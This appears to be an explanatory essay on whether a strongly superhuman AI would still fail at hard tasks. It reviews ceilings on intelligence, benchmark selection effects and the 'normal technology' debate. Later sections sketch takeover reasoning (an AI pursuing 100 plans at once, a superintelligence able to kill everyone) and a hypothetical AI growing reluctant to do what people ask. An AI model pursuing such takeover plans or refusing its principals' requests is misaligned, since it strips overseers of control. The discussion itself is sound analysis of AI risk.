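# Would a Strongly Superhuman AI Still Fail at Hard Tasks? The Debate over a Ceiling on Intelligence

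## What the dispute is about

The dispute is about whether an AI far more capable than any person would still fail at some tasks, and which ones. Forecasters often assume that such a system would succeed at nearly everything it tried. Critics doubt this for largely unrelated reasons, so someone who accepts one may well reject the others.

The question is decades old but became more practical in 2026. In the middle of that year, the economist Noah Smith noted on his blog Noahpinion that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, while people kept driving to work and collecting their paychecks much as before. One explanation Smith considered is that governance and other frictions slow everything down. Another is that intelligence has diminishing returns, so each further gain helps less than the one before.

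### Superintelligence and how it might arrive

A superintelligence, or strongly superhuman AI, is an AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition is close to the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It excludes a system that beats every mathematician but runs a company badly. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines it more strictly, as a mind with as much cognitive ability, computing power and memory as one likes, subject only to the laws of physics. This version is useful for proving limits, because anything such a mind cannot do is also impossible for a lesser one. It is less useful for forecasting, because a task such a mind could do might still be too hard for every AI that anyone manages to build.

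In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument that AI would not stop near the human level. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. Such a machine could therefore design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

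The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument depends on repetition. AI does the research that produces a more capable AI, which then does that research better, and so on. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out, so recursive self-improvement can be under way without an intelligence explosion.

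A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days, months or at most a year or two, though definitions vary. Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes to days, "moderate" if it took months or years, and "slow" if it took decades or centuries, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book. In *AI takeoff*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, a "hard" takeoff can last months. Speed matters because it affects how much time people have to respond. Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to give governments time to react and developers time to test each step, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*.

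Bostrom defined the speed of the rise as the effort going into making the system smarter, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making it smarter by further effort. He expected the effort to climb steeply once the AI itself supplied most of it. If there were a ceiling, recalcitrance would grow without limit until no amount of effort could improve the system any further. The speed of a takeoff does not determine the height at which it ends. AI could shoot up in a month and stop a little above the best humans, or take fifty years and end up far beyond them. Good's argument does not settle how many rounds of improvement there would be, or how much the last machine could do that the first could not.

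### Headroom and ceilings

A ceiling is a level of performance, on one task or in general, that no amount of intelligence can exceed. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance on a task and the ceiling on that task. According to Heninger and Johnson, headroom can be small either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well.

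Tic-tac-toe is their example of the easy kind. Any adult who has thought about the game for an afternoon can avoid losing. Two careful players always draw, and a superintelligence playing a careful person would draw too.

Predicting the weather on a given day months ahead is a task with a low ceiling for everyone. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from historical climate records. This happens because the atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. Suppose that in some town rain falls on three July days in ten, and someone asks in January whether 14 July will be wet. The best available answer is "dry", which is right about seven times in ten. A superintelligence could do little better than a child who gives that answer from an almanac.

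The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes, use chess as their example of a task where human limitations matter so much that AI has far surpassed human performance. They think such tasks are relatively few. They expect many others to have a high "irreducible error", the part of an error rate that even the most capable predictor cannot remove, because the necessary information is not available.

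Before programs beat the human chess champions, nobody could have told from the champions' games how much better chess could be played. People know the ceiling on performance in tic-tac-toe because they can work through every line of play, and they know something about the ceiling on weather forecasts from physics. No comparable calculation exists for most tasks that people care about, such as running a laboratory or winning an election. In much of the disagreement, people are guessing whether those tasks are most like chess, tic-tac-toe or weather forecasting.

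Measurement adds a further difficulty, as chess shows. Statisticians can rate players so that one of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*), ignoring draws. A player ten times as strong as the opponent wins 10 games in 11, and a player a hundred times as strong wins 100 in 101. The familiar Elo rating is, apart from some constants, the logarithm of this strength. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, which means exponential growth in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Progress would seem to have nearly stopped if it were measured by the percentage of games won against that opponent.

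The same thing happens with reliability. A system that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent correct has gained less than one percentage point, but it now runs ten times as long between mistakes. Ord points out that the average time between failures could rise to infinity while the success rate rose only to 100 per cent. A claim that returns are diminishing, or that AI has hit a ceiling, therefore means little unless the scale is specified.

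### Three questions that people run together

The dispute involves three questions: whether intelligence has a maximum, whether more intelligence eventually stops helping on particular tasks, and whether a system at any level of intelligence keeps failing at tasks a little too hard for it. People arguing about the limits of AI easily shift from one question to another, but answering yes to any of them doesn't settle the others.

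To distinguish the three questions, let *P*(*c*, *t*) be the chance that a system of capability *c* succeeds at task *t*. The question about a maximum is whether *c* can grow forever. The question about particular tasks is whether, for a fixed *t*, *P* stops rising as *c* grows, and if so, at what value. The question about the edge of ability is whether, for any fixed *c*, there is always some task worth attempting for which *P* is well below 1.

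If, contrary to fact, playing strength had no upper limit, the chess formula implies that more strength would always help against a fixed opponent, and the chance of winning would approach certainty. But every player, however strong, would still fail at the edge of its ability, losing half its games against an equal and most of its games against someone better.

In tic-tac-toe, more intelligence stops helping almost at once, but this doesn't show whether intelligence can grow without limit. A perfect player also doesn't keep failing, because the game has no harder level. Suppose instead that intelligence did have a maximum, but that every task anyone cared about was within its reach. A system could benefit from every increase in intelligence up to that maximum, then fail at none of those tasks once it got there.

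The distinction also separates two kinds of failure that look alike from outside. Some failures happen at the edge of a system's ability, and a better system, perhaps next year's model, would succeed. Others happen at the ceiling, where no successor will do much better, as when a forecaster misses the rain on 14 July.

Whether intelligence has a maximum depends heavily on what the word means. In posts from March 2026 that Smith quotes, François Chollet, a researcher who specialises in measuring AI, argued that intelligence does have a maximum. He calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, making a mind more intelligent is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, and past some point the ball is so nearly spherical that further polishing makes little difference. According to Ord, Chollet's earlier work similarly treats intelligence as the efficiency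 with which a system learns new skills, or its capability per unit of input, where the inputs include data and computing power.

A ratio of that kind could well have a best possible value, but that would not settle what an AI could do. A learner that already extracted everything it could from its data could still become more capable with more data, more memory or more time to think. Chollet grants that machines will have such advantages, but replies that people can get most of them too, through notebooks, computers and other external tools. Smith is unconvinced, because colleagues have to reduce what they know to explanations simple enough to share, while an AI can work on a vast and diffuse pattern as a whole.

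### Where the rise might stop

An AI that improved itself would probably stop improving at some level, which could be lower than the highest that physics allows. Ord ends a mathematical study of how fast self-improvement could proceed by listing six kinds of ceiling at which AI might level off.

Ord writes that even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments to gain knowledge, would be unable to solve some prediction problems, and could lose at unbalanced games. For example, a perfect chess player who starts with only a king will lose to a competent amateur with a full set of pieces.

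The amount of intelligence that each unit of resource can support sets a lower limit. Even the best possible design needs matter and energy, and the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. A mind that already used all the sun's output could grow only by reaching other stars, and the nearest is more than four light-years away.

Two further ceilings belong to particular technologies. Ord's hardware limit is the performance of the best possible silicon chip, which falls short of what physics permits. Similarly, engineers could have refined the vacuum tube forever without producing a smartphone. The algorithmic limit depends on the method of learning. The best possible neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, might make much poorer use of its computing power than some method nobody has invented. Ord observes that much recent progress came from training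 on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off on tasks without such a check, such as judging whether a novel is good.

Training data sets another limit, because much human skill is never written down. Smith gives an example, though he uses it to make a different point. The German firm Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. No one at the firm can write down how to make them, because the knowledge consists of small tricks spread across many employees. An AI trained on documents would never encounter it. Smith expects this limit to weaken once companies fit their workers and plants with sensors and let AI learn from the recordings.

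The last item on the list is an earlier stall, in which self-improvement ends because of some weakness in the AI that began it. For example, an AI might be able to rewrite the instructions and tools it works with but not the underlying model. Ord thinks such a system might make some improvements but would be very unlikely to take off.

Only the limits of intelligence itself are a ceiling in the strict sense. The others are places where progress might halt until someone supplies more energy, a new kind of chip, a better algorithm or fresh data. Critics who point to a plateau in today's systems may therefore have found only the limit of one method, while enthusiasts who show that physics permits minds vastly better than ours have not shown that self-improvement would reach them. Ord makes the second objection, saying that discussions sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would stop only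 at the limits of intelligence itself and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. If an explosion can stop lower, two that start from different systems may end at different levels. These natural limits all differ from a cap that people impose by law or agreement, such as the shared limits on AI ability relative to people that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

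There are three positions in this dispute. The blogger juggins argued in *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (2025) that an AI at any level of intelligence would still make mistakes, because there is always a harder problem to fail at. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more intelligence soon stops helping, because trained people already perform close to the limit on most of the tasks that matter. Chollet reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of intelligence. Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that the ceiling is far above human level and that the remaining failures will not matter. One reader made this point to juggins by noting that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, but that human mistakes on problems that hard do very little to help chimpanzees in a conflict with humans.

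## The view that there is always a harder problem to fail at

juggins set out this view on 30 January 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where people debate the risks of AI. It is a claim about learners in general, people as well as machines, and it implies that superintelligence would move the failures to harder tasks without ending them.

### How the argument runs

juggins starts by treating intelligence as generalised know-how, the ability to succeed at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Know-how differs from knowledge of facts, since someone can read every book about swimming and still sink. Facts matter to intelligence only so far as they help someone do something.

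juggins next argues that learners acquire know-how by trying, failing and adjusting. A commenter objected that schools and books exist so that people don't have to repeat the failures of others. juggins agreed that facts reduce the number of failures, but replied that most theoretical knowledge began with somebody trying things and writing down what happened. An AI doing something radically new could not learn from other people's failures, as a student can, because nobody would have tried it before.

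The reader suspected that existing data holds a great deal of unextracted know-how, enough to show how to do some things that no one has ever done. The first crewed Moon landing fits both accounts. It succeeded on the first attempt, largely because engineers could calculate what would happen. But they had also spent years watching rockets fail, and a fire on the ground had killed three astronauts. Those failures at parts of the task helped them avoid failing at the whole. It is harder to say whether simulation could replace even those smaller failures.

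On this view, there is always a harder set of tasks beyond those a learner has mastered. Skills carry over from one set to the next, so a learner that generalises well fails less often at the new tasks than a beginner would. juggins holds that generalisation reduces failure but never ends it.

This leaves open how many failures there will be. Suppose an AI fails 100 times while mastering one set of tasks, and better generalisation halves the number with each later set. Although the sets go on forever, the expected failures total only 200 (100 + 50 + 25 and so on), with about 0.2 still to come after the tenth set. If the number fell more slowly, as 100, 50, 33, 25 and so on, the total would grow without limit. The premises are consistent with either series, and an AI following the first would eventually look almost infallible.

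### The learning curves

juggins offers two learning curves as evidence. CoQA is a reading test in which a system answers a conversational series of questions about a passage, with a top score of 100. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 scored 55, and its successor GPT-3 scored 85. Chollet's first ARC-AGI test consists of puzzles on coloured grids, each with a rule to work out from a few examples. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, solved 5 per cent of them, and o3, which the company announced that December, solved 87.5 per cent. Harder tests followed in both cases, including ARC-AGI-2.

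CoQA was a flattering choice, because it was GPT-3's best result among the five reading tests in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. GPT-3 scored within 3 points of the human baseline on CoQA. On QuAC, another test built from conversations, it scored 13 points below a baseline from an older system. On DROP, which requires some arithmetic with the facts in a passage, it was well below human performance. If anything, this helps juggins's case, because GPT-3 was already failing at several harder reading tests when it did well on CoQA, so nobody had to invent one.

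The curves give less support to the claim that know-how comes from failure. GPT-3 learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, then took the CoQA test after seeing only a few worked examples, without practising the task until it stopped making mistakes. It had failed at predicting words an enormous number of times, but most of what it needed for CoQA carried over from that training. A system needs fewer failures to learn a new task when more of its earlier training transfers.

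juggins doubts that AI would run out of things to fail at soon after passing the best humans, because it would be arbitrary if mastery of the universe lay just above human level. Human abilities depend on the brains people happen to have, which have no bearing on how hard the universe's problems are. A chimpanzee able to consider the question might have guessed that mastery lay slightly above chimpanzee level, and would have missed nearly everything people have since learned to do.

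This is a good argument against the idea that hard tasks happen to run out just above human level. It doesn't show that harder tasks go on forever, and it doesn't apply to tasks such as tic-tac-toe, where anyone can check that perfect play is achievable. It can also help juggins's opponents, because if hard tasks extend far beyond human level, then by the time an AI reaches the ones it fails at, it might make almost no errors on any task people now attempt.

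### The incompetence gap

The number of mistakes an AI makes depends on what it attempts as well as how capable it is. The "incompetence gap" is juggins's term for the difference between the tasks an AI will attempt and those it can get right every time. An AI that attempted only what it had mastered would have no gap, however limited its abilities.

Suppose a company uses an AI to move customer databases from one system to another 200 times a year, and the AI does the job correctly 90 per cent of the time. It will fail about 20 times a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of a year without any is 0.9 to the power of 200, or about one in 1.4 billion.

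Next year's model does the same job correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, so it fails about once in five years. The company then gives it work that nobody would have given the old model, such as redesigning the databases while customers are using them. If it succeeds at that work 90 per cent of the time, 200 jobs will again produce about 20 failures. As long as people keep assigning harder tasks, failures may not become rarer, even though each model is far better than the last.

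People often have good reason to accept some failures. If a success gains *G* and a failure loses *L*, a job is worth attempting whenever the chance of success is above *L* / (*G* + *L*). That threshold is 90 per cent when a failure loses nine times what a success gains, and 99.9 per cent when it loses 999 times as much. A sensible AI would therefore tolerate a wide gap where mistakes do little harm and a very narrow one where they are ruinous. Some of what juggins calls incompetence is the failure that comes with attempting useful things.

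This reasoning works only if the AI knows its chance of success. Suppose a success gains *G* and a failure loses 9*G*, and the AI believes it succeeds 95 per cent of the time when the true figure is 80 per cent. It expects to gain half of *G* on each job but loses *G* on average, so it keeps taking on work it should refuse.

juggins thinks that this kind of self-knowledge, or self-calibration, is hardest at the frontier of ability. An AI that has done a job 10,000 times has a good record of how often it fails. One that has done a new job ten times without a mistake has learned much less, since a system that failed 26 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of ten successes in a row. Where the attempts are new there is also little experience to compare them with. Outside help runs short as well, because juggins doubts that people would recognise the mistakes a superintelligence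 was making.

juggins suggests that an AI aware of this might become cautious, and be reluctant to do some of what people asked once its abilities included self-destructive actions they do not understand. That would shrink the gap but make the AI less useful. In the meantime, juggins expects companies to release each new system as it becomes available, and these systems to be impressive but get a lot wrong. This differs from the story in which an AI quietly improves itself from below human level to near omnipotence before anyone sees it fail in public.

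### Tests made out of failures

The cycle juggins describes, in which tests are beaten and replaced, began before either example. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) describes how models approached or passed human scores on all nine tasks of GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. Researchers then assembled a harder benchmark, SuperGLUE, but had to reject most of the tasks that colleagues submitted because the model BERT already did at least as well on them as a majority vote of human crowdworkers. Eight tasks left BERT clear room to improve, and by 2021 newer models had effectively used up that room.

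More recent evidence points the same way, although it does not measure mastery directly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, meaning that those tests no longer separate the best models. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high. To stop very large tests from dominating, the calculation replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a test of 2,500 questions counts as if it had 50. If the leading models all score about 90 per cent on such a test, a spread of up to roughly 3.6 points still counts as high saturation. Five models that all score about 30 per cent could also produce a high index, so the 29 may include tests that the models have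 not mastered.

A more serious problem with using the cycle as evidence is that people build new benchmarks largely from tasks that current models fail, so low scores are partly guaranteed. Bowman and Dahl point out that for any model that makes errors, someone could build a test entirely from the questions it gets wrong. If two models each get 10 questions wrong out of 100, with no overlap, then on a test made from the first model's errors, the first scores zero and the second scores 100 per cent, although they are equally good. Bowman and Dahl worry that this rewards researchers for building models that are different but not better.

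Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe this kind of selection on a large scale. They collected difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, with a prize pool of $500,000, tested each question on several leading models, and rejected those the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed, which human reviewers reduced to a final set of 2,500. The models that the team then tested on this set scored between 2.7 and 13.4 per cent, and Phan and colleagues say that these low scores are "partially by design". The models were also confident in many of their wrong answers, though selecting questions that models get wrong will also select some that they get wrong with confidence.

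The discarded attempts matter as much as the final scores. Specialists with money at stake tried to write questions that the models could not answer, and most of their attempts failed. The score of 2.7 per cent alone would therefore give a very misleading idea of how often those models failed at academic questions in general.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, measured how large the effect can be. Professional linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, some with a grammatical error, and models had to judge which were correct. For the benchmark, the team chose the hardest of the sentences that had fooled at least two of a panel of five models. They later tested five model configurations on 541 other sentences by the same linguists, each of which had fooled at most one panel model. The scores below range from −1 for getting every judgement wrong, through 0 for chance,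 to 1 for perfect judgement.

| Model | Sentences chosen because they fooled models | Other sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.16 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

On the benchmark, GPT-5.4 scores below chance at grammar. On the other sentences it is fairly good, and the rest of the models are very good. Burkert and colleagues treat this second set as a sample of typical errors, but they left out every sentence that two or more panel models had got wrong, so the set is skewed towards easy sentences. Performance on a fair sample of the linguists' sentences would fall between the two scores.

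However, selection does not explain all of the low scores on the benchmark, because a filter can also find tasks that are hard for many models at once. None of the five models in the table was on the panel, so most of the benchmark consists of sentences that one group of models failed on and other models then failed on too. The more panel models had failed on a sentence, the worse the wider set of models did on it. The median score fell from 0.19 on sentences that two panel models had failed on to −0.35 on those that four or five had. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports a similar pattern in earlier language tests. Removing the questions that one model could answer lowered scores across models, and filtering with stronger models left harder questions.

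### What survives the objection

A model's wrong answer to a valid question in *Humanity's Last Exam* is a real failure, however the question was selected. So the benchmarks support the modest claim that, for each model so far, people have found worthwhile tasks at which it fails. Extending that claim to every possible future model is an extrapolation, supported by the argument that mastery is unlikely to lie just above human level.

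The benchmarks say much less about how often an AI would fail in use. With the notation used earlier, where *P*(*c*, *t*) is the chance that a system of capability *c* succeeds at task *t*, the overall failure rate is

failure rate = Σ *w*(*t*) × [1 − *P*(*c*, *t*)],

where *w*(*t*) is the share of all attempts that go to task *t*. A benchmark built from failures puts all the weight on tasks where *P* is low. In ordinary use, the weights depend on what people ask for and what the AI agrees to do. An AI could fail at 95 per cent of the questions on a new exam and at one in 10,000 of the jobs that its users give it.

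juggins's argument therefore needs a premise about demand, namely that people will keep moving the weight towards harder tasks as AI improves. This is plausible for research, where a solved problem is no longer worth working on. It is less plausible for payroll or translating safety notices, where people mostly want the same job done correctly every time. In those jobs, a better AI would simply make fewer mistakes.

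How hard it is to find a failure may be more informative than the score on a test made of failures. When Burkert and colleagues wanted harder sentences for the translation part of their benchmark, they tried 133 candidates, many of which targeted known weaknesses of machine translation. Models still failed on some, but they handled numbers, dates, idioms and several other supposed difficulties almost perfectly. The most reliable way to cause errors was to mention two people of the same gender and use pronouns that only the context could resolve. The team added 22 of the 133 sentences to the benchmark.

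### Wiles's proof and the chimpanzees

The reader who raised Wiles's proof accepted the argument mathematically but doubted its practical importance. Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but a colleague found a gap in it, which Wiles repaired the following year with Richard Taylor's help. Wiles was working at the edge of human ability, and his first attempt failed, as juggins would predict. That failure did not make chimpanzees any safer from humans. The outcome of a conflict depends on whether the stronger side can do what it needs to win, which may be well within its abilities.

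The reader added that an AI might not even need to succeed reliably. It could try 100 plans at once and need only one to work. If each plan had a 5 per cent chance and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 99.4 per cent. That figure is probably too high, since people who discovered one plan might stop the rest. Still, an AI could get what it wanted even if nearly all its plans failed.

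juggins was surprised that anyone had read the post as reassuring. A superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would be able to, in juggins's view, because that task would not stay at the edge of its abilities for long. A blunder might spoil such an attempt, but juggins thought this would reduce the long-term danger very little. The possibility of mistakes adds a further danger, that an AI with no wish to harm anyone might do so by accident, for instance while attempting some very advanced physics. juggins added a footnote to make this clear, and the reader then largely agreed.

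The two of them were talking about different kinds of failure. Wiles's mistake took him a year to fix and hurt nobody else. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists were among the most capable in their field, and their error harmed people who had no part in the test.

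Repeated attempts make this danger worse for the same reason that they help an attacker. If an AI ran 100 experiments, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 per cent. But the danger depends on more than the claim that every mind fails at something. Failure at some of the tasks at the edge of the AI's ability must be able to cause enormous damage, and the AI must attempt those tasks anyway, either because it misjudges the odds or because it does not care who gets hurt. An AI that understood the stakes could limit most of its failures to tasks such as proofs, where mistakes do little harm.

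## The view that more intelligence soon stops helping

According to juggins, a better AI succeeds where the last one failed and then fails at something harder. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect many of the failures that matter to persist, because no person or machine could do much better. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which likens AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they think that trained people with good tools already perform close to the limit at some of the tasks that would give an AI power over others. They offer this as a middle estimate of what will happen and don't assign probabilities to it.

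### Intelligence and power

Drawings of an intelligence explosion often show a single scale, with animals near the bottom, people a little higher and AI far above. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can measure intelligence across species on one scale. They also think intelligence is the wrong thing to measure, because AI's effects depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Human biology has hardly changed since prehistory, but better knowledge and tools now let people alter the planet's climate. In that sense, modern people are already superintelligent compared with their ancestors.

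On this view, people could lose control of an AI only after it gained power. Many who worry about superintelligence assume that nobody could stop it from gaining power, so they try to ensure that it would use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the power from it. An AI might know better than any banker how to run a bank and still be unable to move any money without access to the accounts.

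The complaint about measurement is the weakest part of the case. Scott Alexander and others on the team behind AI 2027, a widely read forecast of a fast takeoff, replied to it in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They cite a satirical paper that claims to prove no machine can be larger than a human, because size is not well defined either. It is hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Similarly, we can tell that Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew even though we can't say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

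The comparison with the jet works without a single scale, because the jet is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person. An AI that beat the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks would be similarly ahead, whatever weight one gave each task. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects a single scale. It holds that even the most capable AI will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such failures do not show that the AI lacks outstanding general intelligence. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right to reject a single scale but wrong about how far AI can surpass people. The joke about size, however, is no evidence that an AI would be far ahead at a task such as winning an election.

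The distinction between intelligence and power is more useful, but people needed intelligence to invent the technology that gives them power. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical essay on Substack, makes this objection and adds that powerful people who are not brilliant themselves hire physicists. Humans went from stone tools to hydrogen bombs with the same brains, so power can grow enormously without any rise in intelligence. But that took tens of thousands of years, and we can't tell from history how long cleverer minds would have needed.

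### People with AI as the comparison

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They argue that people are unusual in being able to use tools and to absorb other intelligences into their own, so the people who use AI become more capable as it improves.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a person with an AI can do at least as well as the AI alone roughly by construction, because the person can hand over any task. Every improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the person, even if the person contributes nothing.

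In practice a person can also make things worse. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, a person 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 23 questions in 100, and the AI will be right on 19 of those. If they go with the person's answer in half the disagreements, the pair will be right only 87.5 per cent of the time. The person would do better to defer every time, unless something about a particular question showed that the AI was wrong.

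Chess shows how such a partnership can change. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. He then promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and for years these teams could beat a computer playing alone. By about 2013, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner had become useless, though Kasparov was still defending the teams in 2017.

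This history refutes the idea that people working with an AI must always outperform the AI alone. It also shows that this advantage can last about fifteen years and then disappear, so if doctors with AI outperform AI alone at a hospital today, that is little evidence about whether they still will in 2040.

The strength of chess programs is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that more intelligence soon stops helping. They concede that a person can hardly improve on a chess program, but they attribute this to the program's speed. Fast calculation decides chess games, and they think few other tasks need it. For tasks that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the whole. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear result, so a program can learn it by playing itself millions of times, which is impossible with election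 campaigns.

### What they predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They mean this particularly for teams of humans, and especially for teams with simple automated tools.

The word "simple" makes the prediction testable. If the human team could use the AI it was competing against, it could copy the AI's answers and never lose. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, later made this less clear by adding that advances in AI may improve both sides of the comparison. They also admit that the original was somewhat vague, because they had not decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasters (events they give a 70 per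 cent chance should happen about 70 per cent of the time) or limited patience in persuaders.

The condition about self-interest rules out much of the existing evidence on persuasion. In a study of dangerous capabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, while others could donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity willingly, and changing one's mind about a fact requires no sacrifice. An AI could do very well on both tests and still be unable to persuade anyone to give up their savings. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, test results were already going against both predictions by 2026.

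### How irreducible error works

The irreducible error that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind comes from randomness in the thing itself. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting, makes the idea exact. It is the square of the gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the available information gives an event a 70 per cent chance and a forecaster gives it probability *q*, the expected score is

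(*q* − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3.

Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, given the available information. A forecaster who says 60 per cent will have an average Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better. The event's own uncertainty accounts for 0.21 of that, and no skill can remove it. The forecaster's ten-point error adds only 0.01, so a superintelligence with the same information could improve the score by no more than that. If trained teams are already this close on most political questions, more intelligence will hardly improve their forecasts.

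The irreducible error depends on the information available. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their guide that they never meant it as a fixed number, since better polling leads to better forecasts. Suppose that half of the events in the example really have a 90 per cent chance and the other half 50 per cent, and that a new poll shows which are which. The best possible average score then improves from 0.21 to 0.17.

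But a cleverer forecaster might make the same improvement without the poll, by finding a pattern in old data that everyone else had missed. In that case, 0.04 of the supposedly irreducible error would have been due to human limitations. We can't tell from the best human forecasters' scores whether the error is irreducible or human, and elections have no counterpart to the physics that limits weather forecasts.

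Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting has a fairly simple computational structure, so huge amounts of computation won't bring the decisive advantage they bring in chess. They conclude that trained teams with simple tools can extract almost all the useful information in the data. This is plausible for a question such as which party will win an election next month, where a few polls and past results provide most of the information. It is less obvious when the question is whether a government will fall within two years, because the relevant evidence might be scattered across thousands of documents in several languages.

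The idea of irreducible error fits persuasion less well, because someone who refuses to hand over their savings is not behaving at random. If there is a ceiling on persuasion, it is probably because people have good reasons to refuse and can walk away, and its height will depend on who is being asked and what they stand to lose.

### Whether the limit is at human level

Alexander and colleagues agree that some tasks have an irreducible error, but they see no reason to place it at human level and doubt that there is a single human level. The best forecaster in a village of 100 will probably lose to the best in a city of a million, who will probably lose to the best in the world. If skill followed a normal curve, those three people would on average be about 2.5, 4.9 and 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, and a larger world population would on average have a still better top forecaster.

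They add that forecasters keep beating the previous best. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed the obvious candidates for the limit of political forecasting. By 2010 the candidates would have been individual "superforecasters", the unusually accurate predictors whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and by 2020 teams of superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor now place the limit at teams with simple tools. Alexander and colleagues also point out that evolution on the African savanna did not select people for making accurate probability forecasts.

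Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misses their point. They reject a biological idea of human ability, and improvement through training, data and tools is central to their thesis. They ask whether Alexander thinks they would expect a savanna-dweller brought to the present to predict elections.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the savanna, but the falling records are still evidence against their view. Each earlier guess at the limit would have been wrong, so the latest one needs better support than the fact that nobody has beaten it yet. But records can keep falling even as the room for improvement shrinks. If the best average scores had been 0.25, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.18, each would have been a new record, yet with an irreducible error of 0.17, the most anyone could still gain would be 0.01. Alexander and colleagues concede that the room for improvement in forecasting may be small, and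 that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

Protein structure is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor's view to explain than chess. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent decades trying to predict that shape from the sequence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that people levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. These people were specialists with good prediction software, yet much of their remaining error turned out to be reducible. The essay also argues that they were not held back by lack of speed, which undermines the claim that speed is the main human weakness.

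However, AlphaFold's success doesn't show that more intelligence could bring similar gains in election forecasting. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, so researchers had the information but lacked a method for using it. Nobody knows how much of an election result could be predicted from data that exists six months before the vote.

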